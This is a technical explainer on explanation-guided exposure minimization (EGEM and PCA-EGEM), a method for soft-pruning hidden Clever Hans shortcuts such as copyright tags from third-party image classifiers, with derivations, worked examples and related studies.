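# Pruning hidden Clever Hans strategies from neural networks with user-approved explanations

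## How can a model rely on a shortcut that its user has checked for and not found?

An image-classifying neural network learns from labeled examples, and it can pick up any pattern that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the task. If many of the horse photographs in the training set carry a copyright tag, the network may learn to answer "horse" when the tag is present. Researchers call it a Clever Hans strategy when a network predicts correctly by using a cue that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. The cue, here the tag, is a spurious feature.

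Explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM) is a method for weakening Clever Hans strategies in a network that somebody else has trained. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) proposed it in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* for cases where the user has looked for such a strategy with suitable tools and found nothing. In outline, the method scales down the parts of the network that are not used on the user's approved examples.

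### The horse and the copyright tag

Clever Hans strategies are named after a horse in Berlin that, in the early 1900s, appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. A commission of experts apparently confirmed the feat. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they did not know the answers to, and Hans failed. He had been reading small cues in the questioner's posture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws a parallel with machine learning, where a high score confirms that the answers are correct but does not show how the system reached them. Pfungst got his result by changing the conditions, and more questions of the old kind would not have overturned the commission's verdict.

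The copyright tag is a real case, reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The researchers studied a classifier of an older type than neural networks, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 images. About one fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner. The model could no longer classify a picture as a horse after the researchers cut the tag out, and its answer for a photograph of a Ferrari changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it.

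The model's test accuracy on horses had been excellent because the test images carried the same tags. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the competition's organizers and participants had overlooked the tags for many years. More generally, Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data. A shortcut that helps in training therefore also helps in every standard check, and accuracy drops only when the model is given data from a new environment.

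### What a heatmap shows

A neuron is a unit that adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. Its output for a particular image is its activation. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one neuron's activation affects another neuron. A layer is a group of neurons that take their inputs from the group before them. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

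Since accuracy reveals so little about how a model works, researchers turned to explanations. In this field an explanation is a set of relevance scores saying how much each part of the input contributed to one prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that matters most for EGEM, starts from the score of the predicted class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original score:

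$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

where *f(x)* is the class score for image *x* and *R_p* is the relevance of pixel *p*. Coloring the pixels by their relevance gives a heatmap. For the PASCAL VOC model, the heatmap of a horse picture was brightest in the lower left corner, on the tag. For a neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues adapted to the same images, it was brightest on the horse and rider. Both models had excellent accuracy.

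A user checks a model by comparing the bright regions of its heatmaps with what she knows about the task. She accepts a horse detector's explanation if the heatmap highlights the horse and rejects it if the heatmap highlights lettering in the corner of the image. Linhardt and colleagues simulated such a user for a network that detects blond hair in portraits. They kept 200 correctly classified examples whose LRP scores fell mainly on the hair, and treated those explanations as approved.

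A user can overlook a shortcut that is visible in the available images. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes and missed that their own neural network recognized airplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the image borders. They found this shortcut only with spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. EGEM addresses shortcuts that even a perfect inspector with perfect tools would miss, because the features they rely on are absent from the available images.

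### A model from somebody else

Linhardt and colleagues consider a user with a network that a third party trained and that may contain a Clever Hans strategy. She cannot get the training data, and the limited set of her own images that she uses to check the network doesn't contain the spurious feature. On those images the predictions are correct and the explanations look right. In the running example, her photographs of horses and cats have no copyright tags, the network labels them correctly, and every heatmap highlights the animal. After she puts the network to use, somebody uploads a cat photograph with a copyright tag, and the network classifies it as a horse.

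The user's check could not have revealed the shortcut, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two neurons feed the horse score, one that responds to the shape of a horse with a weight of 1, and one that responds to copyright tags with a weight of 3. A horse photograph without a tag gives them activations of 2 and 0, so the horse score is 2, all of the relevance goes to the shape neuron, and the heatmap highlights the horse. A cat photograph with a tag gives them activations of 0 and 1, so the horse score is 3. If the cat score is 2, the network answers "horse".

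The weight of 3 was in the network all along. But in LRP and related methods, a neuron's relevance has its activation as a factor, so a neuron that stays at zero gets no relevance however large its weight. More clean horse photographs would not reveal the weight, because the neuron would stay at zero on those too. The heatmaps are accurate and the user reads them correctly, but they explain only the predictions she has seen. She would be mistaken to treat them as a description of the whole network.

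A user's sample is more likely to lack a spurious feature if the feature is rare. Linhardt and colleagues report that colored patches appear in 1.5 percent of the training images of ordinary moles in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs. They also report that 43.8 percent of the carton images in ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled photographs, carry a watermark. If the user's images came at random from the same source as the training data, a sample of 50 mole images would have a 47 percent chance of containing no patches, while a sample of 50 carton images would almost certainly contain a watermark.

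A rare cue can be missing from the user's images by chance, but a common one will be missing only if those images come from a different source than the training images, such as a clinic that does not use patches. In the experiments, the researchers removed the images with patches or watermarks from the user's sample by hand. This seems a reasonable stand-in for a user with a different image source, though it also guarantees that the method's main assumption holds.

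### Can people spot a shortcut that nobody has warned them about?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with known flaws and tested whether explanations would expose them. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or named dog breeds. To create the flaws, the researchers added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

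To confirm that a model depended on the signal, they took images without it that the model assigned to another class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the class that had carried it in training. They called a model spurious if more than 85 percent switched, and normal if fewer than 10 percent did for every signal and class. They then examined three kinds of explanation: heatmaps from four methods (not including LRP), scores for how much a class depends on a concept the user has chosen, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

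When a spurious model was given images that contained the tag, its heatmaps mostly highlighted it. On the bone age task, the similarity between the actual heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. With the blurred background, the same comparison gave 0.13 to 0.21, so the heatmaps failed to reveal the blur even when it was in the image. Heatmaps also gave false alarms for normal models, which ignored the tag. They still highlighted the tag considerably, with similarities to the ideal tag heatmap of 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks.

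The case closest to EGEM is a spurious model explained on clean images. Adebayo and colleagues compared its heatmaps with those of a normal model on the same images, reasoning that if the two look alike, the user gets no warning. For the bone age models with the tag, three heatmap methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, and the fourth scored 0.75. They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The scores support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests, because 0.35 is weak similarity by the paper's own scale, so the heatmaps of the two models did differ. But the scores don't measure whether anyone would recognize the difference as a sign of trouble. Two sound models may also produce different heatmaps, and a user with a single downloaded network has no normal model to compare it with. The concept scores gave a clearer result. When nobody tested for the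 tag itself, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious model's scores for the bones of the hand from the normal model's.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants judged a dog breed classifier and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend deploying it. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other unwarned. These are the median ratings that Adebayo and colleagues report:

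| What participants saw | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, unwarned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned gave the spurious model a 3 if they saw any explanation and a 4 if they saw only predictions. Explanations made people a little more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and those who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. Only people who had both the concept scores and the warning gave ratings below the midpoint. Just 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, so the results apply better to a mixed group of users than to specialists auditing a model for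 a hospital.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general verdict, proposing another way to measure how well explanations expose unknown spurious signals and arguing that some explanations may be effective. The disagreement is about how much explanations of clean images can reveal about such signals, and it does not affect Adebayo and colleagues' practical advice. To confirm that a model relies on a visible signal, they advise computing heatmaps on images that contain the signal, for the class that goes with it. A user can do this only if she already suspects the signal.

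### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Shortcuts of this kind keep turning up in models and datasets that people use. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) examined five collections of speech recordings used to develop automatic tests for conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease. They cut out the speech and trained classifiers on what remained, mostly silence and background noise. On TORGO, which has recordings of people with and without the speech disorder dysarthria, a classifier given only the non-speech parts reached an F1 score (a common accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.90, against 0.87 for the full recordings. For depression, both scores were 0.74. On one of the Parkinson's datasets, the non-speech parts gave only 0.46, against 0.74 for the full recordings, so the problem varies between datasets. TORGO also has just 15 speakers, which leaves about three for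 testing.

In that study, an analysis of the TORGO classifier showed that it depended mainly on loudness, which may reflect where the microphone stood. After Jouaiti and Ma evened out the loudness and trained again, the most important features described the resonances of the voice, which a speech therapist could easily approve as a sensible basis for a diagnosis. Yet a classifier given only the silent parts of the evened-out recordings still scored 0.92. Background cues were therefore still present after the explanation had come to look sensible, though this does not prove that the full-speech classifier used them, and Jouaiti and Ma do not claim that it did.

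In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that edits a chest X-ray to add a chosen finding while keeping the rest of the anatomy largely the same. They used it to test models that anyone can download. When they added one finding to scans that had none, the predictions for other findings changed in every model. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised those predictions by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of that rise may be legitimate, since the tool often enlarged the heart when the prompt asked for something else, and some conditions do occur together. Still, the effect appeared only when the researchers added a finding to the scans.

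Models built on a pretrained model can also inherit its flaws. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues trained a COVID-19 detector on top of PubMedCLIP, a publicly available medical image model. The detector's balanced accuracy was 88.6 percent, but on the more varied of its two data sources it raised a false alarm for 40 percent of the patients without COVID-19. They used explanations to trace the false alarms to PubMedCLIP, which treated X-rays as similar because they had similar text annotations. The explanations revealed this because the images the researchers inspected included annotated X-rays. A hospital with only unannotated scans could not have found the flaw this way.

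### Clean and poisoned accuracy

To measure how much a model depends on a spurious feature, Linhardt and colleagues test it twice. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test data without the feature. Poisoned accuracy is its accuracy on the same data after they add the feature to every example of every class, so that both horses and cats carry the copyright tag. Because nothing else changes between the tests, any gap comes from the tag, except where the tag covers part of the animal. If a share *q* of the images carries the tag, the expected accuracy is (1 − *q*) times the clean accuracy plus *q* times the poisoned accuracy.

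Poisoned accuracy is a severe test, but not the worst case. Suppose half the test images show horses and half show cats, and the tag completely decides the network's answer. If every image is tagged, the network calls them all horses and scores 50 percent, because it is still right about the horses. If only the cats were tagged, it would get every cat wrong.

Whoever runs such a benchmark can compute both numbers because she knows what the tag looks like and can paste it in. The user of a third-party model can compute only clean accuracy, because she has no copy of the tag and does not know that it exists.

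## How does the method turn approved examples into a pruning rule?

A user without a copy of the tag cannot train her network to ignore it, but she does have approved examples, which are images that the network classifies correctly and whose explanations she accepts. EGEM uses them to set up an optimization problem that aims to keep their explanations unchanged while making the network respond to as little else as possible. Under several simplifying assumptions, the solution is one coefficient between 0 and 1 for each neuron.

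### Keeping the explanations and reducing the exposure

Linhardt and colleagues start from an original network with parameters *θ_old*, meaning its weights and the constants that its neurons add to their sums. They look for a refined network with the same architecture and new parameters *θ* that solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathcal{R}(x,\theta)-\mathcal{R}(x,\theta_{\text{old}})\|^2+\Omega(x,\theta)\,\right]$$

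E is the average over the approved examples *x*. *R(x, θ)* contains the relevance scores that explain the prediction for *x*, so the squared difference measures how far the explanations have moved from the ones the user accepted. *Ω(x, θ)* measures exposure, which is how strongly the output would respond if a given part of the network became active.

The method needs both terms. With only the explanation term, the original network would already be a perfect solution, because its explanations would match the originals exactly. With only the exposure term, the best network would ignore its input. Together, the terms favor removing the response to the copyright tag. Changing the tag neuron's weight from 3 to 0 leaves the heatmap of every untagged photograph the same, so the explanation term stays at zero while the exposure term gets smaller.

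The method is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's behavior, usually its outputs. Here the refined network must reproduce both the original's outputs and its explanations, but only on the approved examples.

In this general form the problem is too hard to solve. The objective is a highly nonlinear function of all the network's weights, so a search may get stuck at a solution far from the best one. Some explanation methods also need many runs of the network for one image, and a search would have to repeat these runs for every approved example each time it changed the weights. Linhardt and colleagues therefore simplify the problem by changing the weights of one layer at a time and considering only explanation methods whose scores have a particular form.

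### A form that three explanation methods share

Take neuron *i* in the layer under revision and neuron *j* in the next layer. Neuron *i* has the activation *a_i*, and the weight between the two is *w_ij*. Neuron *j* first computes the sum

$$z_j=\sum_i a_i w_{ij}+b_j$$

where *b_j* is a constant. The fixed function that follows is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The relevance of neuron *i* has to split into one share for each neuron *j* that it feeds, so that *R_i* is the sum of the shares *R_ij*. Each share must have the form

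$$R_{ij}=a_i\,\rho(w_{ij})\,d_j$$

The function *ρ* increases with the weight and is zero when the weight is zero; in the simplest case it is the weight itself. The factor *d_j* measures how much neuron *j* matters for the class score. In the horse example, both neurons feed the horse score directly, so *d_j* is 1 for each. For an untagged horse photograph, the shares are 2 × 1 = 2 for the shape neuron and 0 × 3 = 0 for the tag neuron.

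Gradient × Input, one of the simplest explanation methods, has this form. It multiplies each activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score *y* changes as the activation changes. In a plain layered network, activation *a_i* affects the score only through the sums *z_j*, and raising it by one unit raises *z_j* by *w_ij*. The chain rule then gives

$$R_i=a_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}=\sum_j a_i\,w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}$$

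so *ρ* is the identity and *d_j* is the gradient of the score with respect to *z_j*. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path that starts with all activations at zero and ends at their actual values. The weight and the final activation are the same all along the path and can be taken out of the average. What remains, the average gradient with respect to *z_j*, is *d_j*.

LRP divides the relevance *R_j* of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions *a_i ρ(w_ij)*. Its shares therefore have the required form too, with

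$$d_j=\frac{R_j}{\epsilon+\sum_k a_k\,\rho(w_{kj})},\qquad \rho(w)=w+\gamma\max(0,w)$$

where the sum runs over all neurons *k* that feed neuron *j*. The constant *ε* keeps the division stable when the sum is close to zero, and *γ* gives extra weight to positive contributions. Setting both to zero leaves what *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists as the z-rule. The resemblance to Gradient × Input is close. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows, Gradient × Input reproduces the LRP rule for a linear layer exactly when *ε* is zero.

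The first approximation Linhardt and colleagues then make is to treat *d_j* as constant while they adjust the layer's weights. In LRP, *d_j* depends on these weights through its denominator. In Gradient × Input, changing a weight changes *z_j*, which may switch later neurons on or off and so alter the gradient. The approximation is exact for Gradient × Input in the last layer, where *z_j* is the class score itself, so the gradient is always 1.

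### The problem for a single layer

With the other layers fixed and *d_j* held constant, the objective becomes

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{ij}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_{ij}(w_{ij})-R_{ij}(w_{ij}^{\text{old}})\right)^2+\lambda\,s_{ij}(w_{ij})^2\right],\qquad s_{ij}(w_{ij})=\rho(w_{ij})\,d_j$$

The explanation term now compares individual shares. This is stricter than comparing heatmaps or the relevance of whole neurons, because different shares can add up to the same total. The exposure *s_ij* is the share with the activation factored out, so it measures how much relevance one unit of activation in neuron *i* would produce through neuron *j*. The positive number *λ* sets the weight of exposure relative to changes in the explanations.

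The method works because the explanation term includes the activation *a_i* and the exposure term does not. The tag neuron has zero activation on every approved photograph, so changing its weight does not affect the explanation term. With *λ* = 0.1 and *d_j* = 1, the exposure term is 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 at the original weight and zero when the weight is zero. The best weight for the tag neuron is therefore 0.

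The shape neuron has an activation of 2 and an original weight of 1, so the quantity to minimize is (2*w* − 2)² + 0.1*w*². Lowering the weight reduces the exposure but also changes an explanation the user approved. The minimum is at *w* = 0.976.

### The derivation

Each term in the sum contains only one weight, so it can be minimized separately. For one pair of neurons, write *u* for *ρ(w_ij)* and *u_old* for its original value. These two numbers are the same for every approved example, which means that they can be moved outside the average:

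$$E_{ij}=(u-u_{\text{old}})^2\;\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]+\lambda\,u^2\;\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]$$

As a function of *u* this is a parabola that opens upward, with its minimum where the derivative is zero:

$$2\,(u-u_{\text{old}})\;\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]+2\lambda\,u\;\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]=0$$

Moving the terms with *u* to one side and dividing gives

$$u=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]}\;u_{\text{old}}$$

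The last step goes from *u* back to the weight. For the methods above, *ρ* multiplies positive weights by 1 + *γ* and leaves negative weights unchanged. Shrinking a weight does not change its sign, so shrinking *u* by some fraction is the same as shrinking the weight by that fraction. The result is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]}\;w_{ij}^{\text{old}}$$

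This is a closed form, so one calculation gives the answer without a search. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the rule can shrink or remove a connection but cannot strengthen or reverse one. Linhardt and colleagues call this soft pruning because ordinary pruning deletes connections outright. The function *ρ* also drops out, so the choice of explanation method affects the result only through *d_j*.

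### From one coefficient per weight to one per neuron

Linhardt and colleagues then make a second approximation. If *a_i* and *d_j* are statistically independent across the approved examples, or at least if their squares are uncorrelated, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The factor E[*d_j*²] then appears in every term of the fraction and cancels:

$$c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

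All weights that leave neuron *i* now have the same coefficient. Scaling them all by *c_i* has the same effect on the next layer as scaling the neuron's activation, so the user can leave the weights unchanged and insert a small layer that replaces *a_i* with *c_i a_i*. She no longer needs gradients or relevance scores to compute the coefficients, and she uses the explanations only to decide which examples to approve.

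The independence assumption can change which connections are pruned. Suppose neuron *i* responds to whiskers and neuron *j* is the horse score. When the network classifies a cat correctly, the explanation is about the cat score, so *d_j* for the horse score is zero. When it classifies a horse correctly, *d_j* is 1 but the whisker neuron is inactive. The product of *a_i* and *d_j* is therefore zero for every approved example, and the exact rule deletes the connection, even though it may be useful, for instance because it lowers the horse score when an image shows whiskers. If the whisker neuron has an activation of 2 on cats and cats make up half of the examples, E[*a_i*²] is 2, and the simplified rule with *λ* = 0.1 keeps 95 percent of the connection's weight. This helps when the connection is useful, but the simplified rule would also keep a harmful connection if the neuron behind it were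 often active for legitimate reasons.

The coefficients also show when it is safe to treat *d_j* as constant. If a neuron has the same activation *a* on all approved examples, pruning lowers it by *aλ*/(*a*² + *λ*). This loss is small when the activation is close to zero, and also when it is large, because the coefficient is then close to 1. The loss is at most half the square root of *λ*, or about 0.16 for *λ* = 0.1. Pruning each neuron therefore changes the next layer's sums on the approved examples only a little, although many small changes can add up in a wide layer or over several layers.

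### A worked example

Return to the horse detector. Suppose that over all approved photographs, horses and cats together, the mean squared activation is 4 for the shape neuron and also 4 for the neuron behind the cat score. The tag neuron responds faintly to railings and other fine patterns, so its mean squared activation is 0.01. With *λ* = 0.1,

$$c_{\text{shape}}=\frac{4}{4+0.1}=0.976,\qquad c_{\text{tag}}=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.1}=0.091$$

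Before pruning, the tagged cat photograph had a horse score of 3 and a cat score of 2. After pruning, the horse score is 3 × 0.091 = 0.27 and the cat score is 2 × 0.976 = 1.95, so the network classifies the photograph as a cat. For an untagged horse photograph, the score from the shape neuron falls from 2 to 1.95.

The coefficient depends on how the mean squared activation compares with *λ*:

| Mean squared activation | Share kept at λ = 0.1 | Share kept at λ = 1 |
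|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.976 | 0.800 |

A neuron keeps half of its signal when its mean squared activation equals *λ*. A larger *λ* removes more signal from both the tag neuron and the useful neurons. The user has to choose *λ* without being able to measure the shortcut.

The mean squared activation depends on both how often and how strongly a neuron is active. A neuron that responds to horses seen from behind, for example, might reach an activation of 2 on one approved image in 400 and 0 on the rest. Its mean squared activation is also 4/400 = 0.01, so the rule prunes it as heavily as the tag neuron.

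The coefficient does not depend on the size of the weight. If the tag neuron's weight were 30 and its coefficient still 0.091, the tagged cat would have a horse score of 2.7 after pruning, and the network would still answer "horse". Pruning removes a neuron's whole signal only if the neuron never activates on the approved data.

Pruning several layers makes the difference larger. If a tag's signal passed through three layers, each time in a neuron with a coefficient of 0.091, and nothing else changed, less than a thousandth of it would remain. With a coefficient of 0.976 in each layer, 93 percent of a signal would remain. This calculation assumes that the two signals stay in separate neurons throughout, which a real network does not guarantee.

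### Convolutional layers

Most layers of an image classifier are convolutional. Such a layer slides many small filters over the image, and each filter's responses across all positions form a grid of activations called a channel, or feature map. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, the method cannot assign a separate coefficient to each position.

EGEM prunes whole channels. It sums each channel's activations over all positions, computes one coefficient from the sum, and multiplies every activation in the channel by it. Linhardt and colleagues note that this rule follows exactly from the layer-wise objective only when the feature maps are infinitely large or wrap around at the edges and the filter moves one position at a time, so that every activation meets every weight of the filter. In an ordinary layer the rule is approximate, because activations near the border may meet only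 some of the weights, and a filter that moves two positions at a time skips some combinations everywhere.

EGEM also applies each channel's coefficient across the whole image, so it cannot prune a channel in the corner and keep it in the center. If the same channel responds to the letters of a watermark and to the edges of a horse's legs, it will be active on the approved images of horses, and EGEM will keep its response to the watermark too.

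### Pruning directions instead of neurons

In any layer, a single neuron may contribute both to strategies that the user has checked and to hidden ones. EGEM can separate these strategies only if they use different neurons, so Linhardt and colleagues propose a variant, PCA-EGEM, that prunes combinations of neurons.

The variant relies on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to describe how data vary. Think of the activations of a layer with *n* neurons as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each approved example gives one point, and together they form a cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is widest, then the widest direction at right angles to it, and so on. These are the principal directions, written *U_k*. PCA-EGEM describes each set of activations **a** by its position along these directions, measured from the center **ā** of the cloud. It scales each position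 and then converts the result back into activations:

$$h_k=U_k^{\top}(\mathbf{a}-\bar{\mathbf{a}}),\qquad h_k\leftarrow c_k h_k,\qquad \mathbf{a}\leftarrow\sum_k U_k h_k+\bar{\mathbf{a}}$$

$$c_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]+\lambda}$$

The coefficient has the same form as before, with the position *h_k* in place of the activation *a_i*. The earlier derivation still applies because the conversion from positions back to activations is a linear layer whose weights are the entries of *U_k*. Since positions are measured from the center of the cloud, E[*h_k*²] is the variance of the approved data along direction *k*.

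In an example with two neurons, the two always rise and fall together on the approved images, so the cloud lies on a line in the direction (1, 1)/√2. The position *t* along this line, counted from zero, has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, as it would if *t* were 0 for half of the images and 4 for the other half. A copyright tag raises the first neuron and lowers the second by the same amount, which is a shift at right angles to the line, in the direction (1, −1)/√2. If a later layer uses the difference between the two neurons, the tag affects the answer, even though the difference is zero on every approved image.

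EGEM computes a coefficient for each neuron separately. The mean of *t*² is the variance plus the squared mean, 4 + 4 = 8. Each neuron accounts for half of it, so both have a mean squared activation of 4, and with *λ* = 0.1 both coefficients are 0.976. Scaling both neurons by 0.976 also scales their difference by 0.976, so 97.6 percent of the tag's signal gets through.

PCA-EGEM finds a variance of 4 along (1, 1)/√2 and a variance of 0 along (1, −1)/√2. The coefficients are 0.976 and 0, so the tag's signal disappears while the variation that the user has checked survives almost intact. For an image with *t* = 2 and a tag of strength 1, the activations are:

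| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Remaining tag signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.12 | 0.71 | 1 |
| After EGEM | 2.07 | 0.69 | 0.976 |
| After PCA-EGEM | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The separation is this clean only because the tag's direction is at right angles to everything in the approved data. If the tag instead raised the first neuron by 1 and left the second alone, half of that change would lie along (1, 1), where the approved data vary. PCA-EGEM would keep nearly all of that half, so both neurons would rise by 0.49. Linhardt and colleagues expect the widest principal directions to represent the strategies visible in the user's data and the hidden strategies to lie mostly outside them, but whether this holds for a particular shortcut depends on the network.

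The centering in PCA-EGEM also protects against unusual changes in a neuron that is always active. If a neuron has an activation of exactly 2 on every approved image, EGEM gives it a coefficient of 0.976, so when a new image drives it to 10, the next layer receives 9.76. PCA-EGEM keeps its output at 2 for every image because its activation has no variance on the approved images. Under very strong pruning, EGEM pushes all activations toward zero, whereas PCA-EGEM pushes them toward their average on the approved data.

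The number of approved examples limits how many directions PCA-EGEM can keep, because *n* points vary along at most *n* − 1 directions. In one test, Linhardt and colleagues refined the image classifier VGG-16 on a two-class task, using 700 images per class. Two of its layers have 4,096 neurons each. The 1,400 images vary along at most 1,399 directions in each of these layers, so PCA-EGEM removes all variation along the remaining 2,697 or more, whatever the value of *λ*.

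The same filter also arises from an objective without explanations. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies conceptors, which are soft filters for the activations of language models. A conceptor is the matrix that best reproduces a set of activations under a penalty *λ* on the size of its entries. It scales activations along a principal direction with variance *r* by *r*/(*r* + *λ*), which equals the PCA-EGEM coefficient when the activations are centered on their mean.

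### The procedure

In practice, refining a network with EGEM or PCA-EGEM takes these steps:

1. Collect approved examples. The user runs her images through the network and keeps those with a correct prediction and an acceptable explanation. In the portrait test, Linhardt and colleagues accepted an image if at least 75 percent of the absolute LRP relevance fell inside a mask around the usual position of the hair. For the watermark, frame and patch benchmarks they accepted every correctly classified image without the spurious feature, with no check of individual explanations.

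2. Balance the classes. Every class should contribute the same number of examples, since otherwise the neurons for a rare class would have low average activations and lose too much of their signal. If a class has too few approved images, the user repeats some of them.

3. Choose the layers to refine. In VGG-16 and ResNet50, another widely used image classifier, Linhardt and colleagues inserted the scaling after every block of layers. They also inserted it after each ReLU that follows a convolutional or fully connected layer outside the blocks. In the language model DistilBERT they refined the output layer of each attention block, the part that combines information from different words.

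4. Run the approved examples through the network and record the activations at each chosen layer. For a convolutional layer, EGEM adds up each channel's activations over all positions.

5. Compute the averages. EGEM needs the mean squared activation of each neuron or channel. PCA-EGEM needs the mean activations, the principal directions and the variance along each direction.

6. Set *λ* for each layer, guided by how much clean accuracy the user is prepared to lose, and compute the coefficients.

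7. Insert the scaling layers. EGEM multiplies each neuron or channel by its coefficient. PCA-EGEM subtracts the mean, scales the activations along the principal directions, converts them back and adds the mean again. The original weights stay as they were, and the network needs no further training.

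## What do the explanations add to a sample of clean data?

In the procedure above, the user looks at explanations only in the first step, to decide which images to keep. Every later step uses activations. All three authors belong to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute, whose *Publication Highlight* on the paper also lists the steps without mentioning explanations.

Explanations could still matter because the exact rule contains the factor *d_j*, which comes from the explanation, and because the user's approval determines which examples enter the averages.

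### The factor that cancels

Dividing the top and bottom of the exact rule by E[*d_j*²] shows what the factor does:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{m_{ij}}{m_{ij}+\lambda}\,w_{ij}^{\text{old}},\qquad m_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]}$$

Here *m_ij* is a weighted average of neuron *i*'s squared activation, in which an approved example gets more weight if neuron *j* mattered more to its prediction. The simplified rule weights all examples equally, so the explanations contribute only the weights in *m_ij*.

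The weights can make a difference. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to copyright tags and weakly to cat fur, and contributes to the horse score with a weight of 3. Its activation is 0.5 on approved cat photographs, which adds 1.5 to the horse score, less than the cat score of 2. It does not activate on horse photographs. A tag on a cat photograph raises its activation to 1.5, so the horse score becomes 4.5 and the network classifies the photograph as a horse.

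If half of the approved photographs show cats, the neuron's mean squared activation is 0.125. With *λ* = 0.1, the simplified rule keeps 56 percent of the neuron's signal, and the tagged cat still gets a horse score of 2.5. The exact rule gives the cat photographs no weight for this connection, because the horse score plays no part in explaining the answer "cat". It deletes the connection, and the network classifies the tagged cat as a cat.

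The same weighting would also delete useful connections, such as the one that lowers the horse score when an image shows whiskers. The formulas don't determine which effect is larger in a real network, and Linhardt and colleagues tested only the simplified rule.

The choice of what to explain also matters. In the last layer, explaining the winning class's score with Gradient × Input makes *d_j* 1 for that class and 0 for the others. If the user of a two-class network instead explains the difference between the two scores, *d_j* is 1 for one class and −1 for the other on every image. Its square is then always 1, so the exact and simplified rules are the same.

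According to BIFOLD, the aim is to keep the parts of the network needed to classify the clean data correctly. The simplified rule instead measures activity, so a neuron that responds to the fence behind every horse keeps its signal even if all the heatmaps show that the fence contributed nothing.

Pruning by activity alone predates EGEM. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) defends networks against backdoors, which are behaviors that an attacker trains into a network and sets off with a trigger. It removes neurons that stay dormant on clean images, which takes one run of the network per image, and then trains the network further on clean data. This doesn't require anyone to inspect explanations. In its tests, accuracy on clean data fell by at most 0.2 percent.

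### How the experiments simulated approval

No human users took part in the EGEM experiments. In the main benchmarks, Linhardt and colleagues counted every correctly classified example without the artifact as approved, so the work of approving examples consisted of removing the artifact.

They did this by hand for the skin lesions and the carton watermarks. For the gray frame, they used a script that compared several border pixels with the frame's shade of gray. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they had pasted a three-pixel mark onto 70 percent of the eights. There they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, and picked one of those numbers and a threshold that put all the marked eights on one side. They could then draw clean samples from the 39,942 images on the other side.

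These steps imitate a user whose images happen to lack the artifact. They do not imitate a user who studies heatmaps.

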